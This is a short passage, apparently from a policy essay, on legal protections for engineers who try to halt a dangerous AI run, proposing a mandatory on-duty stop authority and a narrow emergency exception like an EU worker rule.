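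The engineer can usually also report the danger, refuse to continue their own work, or ask someone with authority to stop the run. Asking is useless if nobody with that authority is awake or willing to listen. So a law could require large developers to keep someone on duty who may order a stop, and could give that person the same protection as the safety lead.

Legislators could also add a narrow emergency exception, like the EU rule for workers who cannot reach a superior. This exception would not protect the on-call engineer in the example if managers were available and had ordered the launch to continue.
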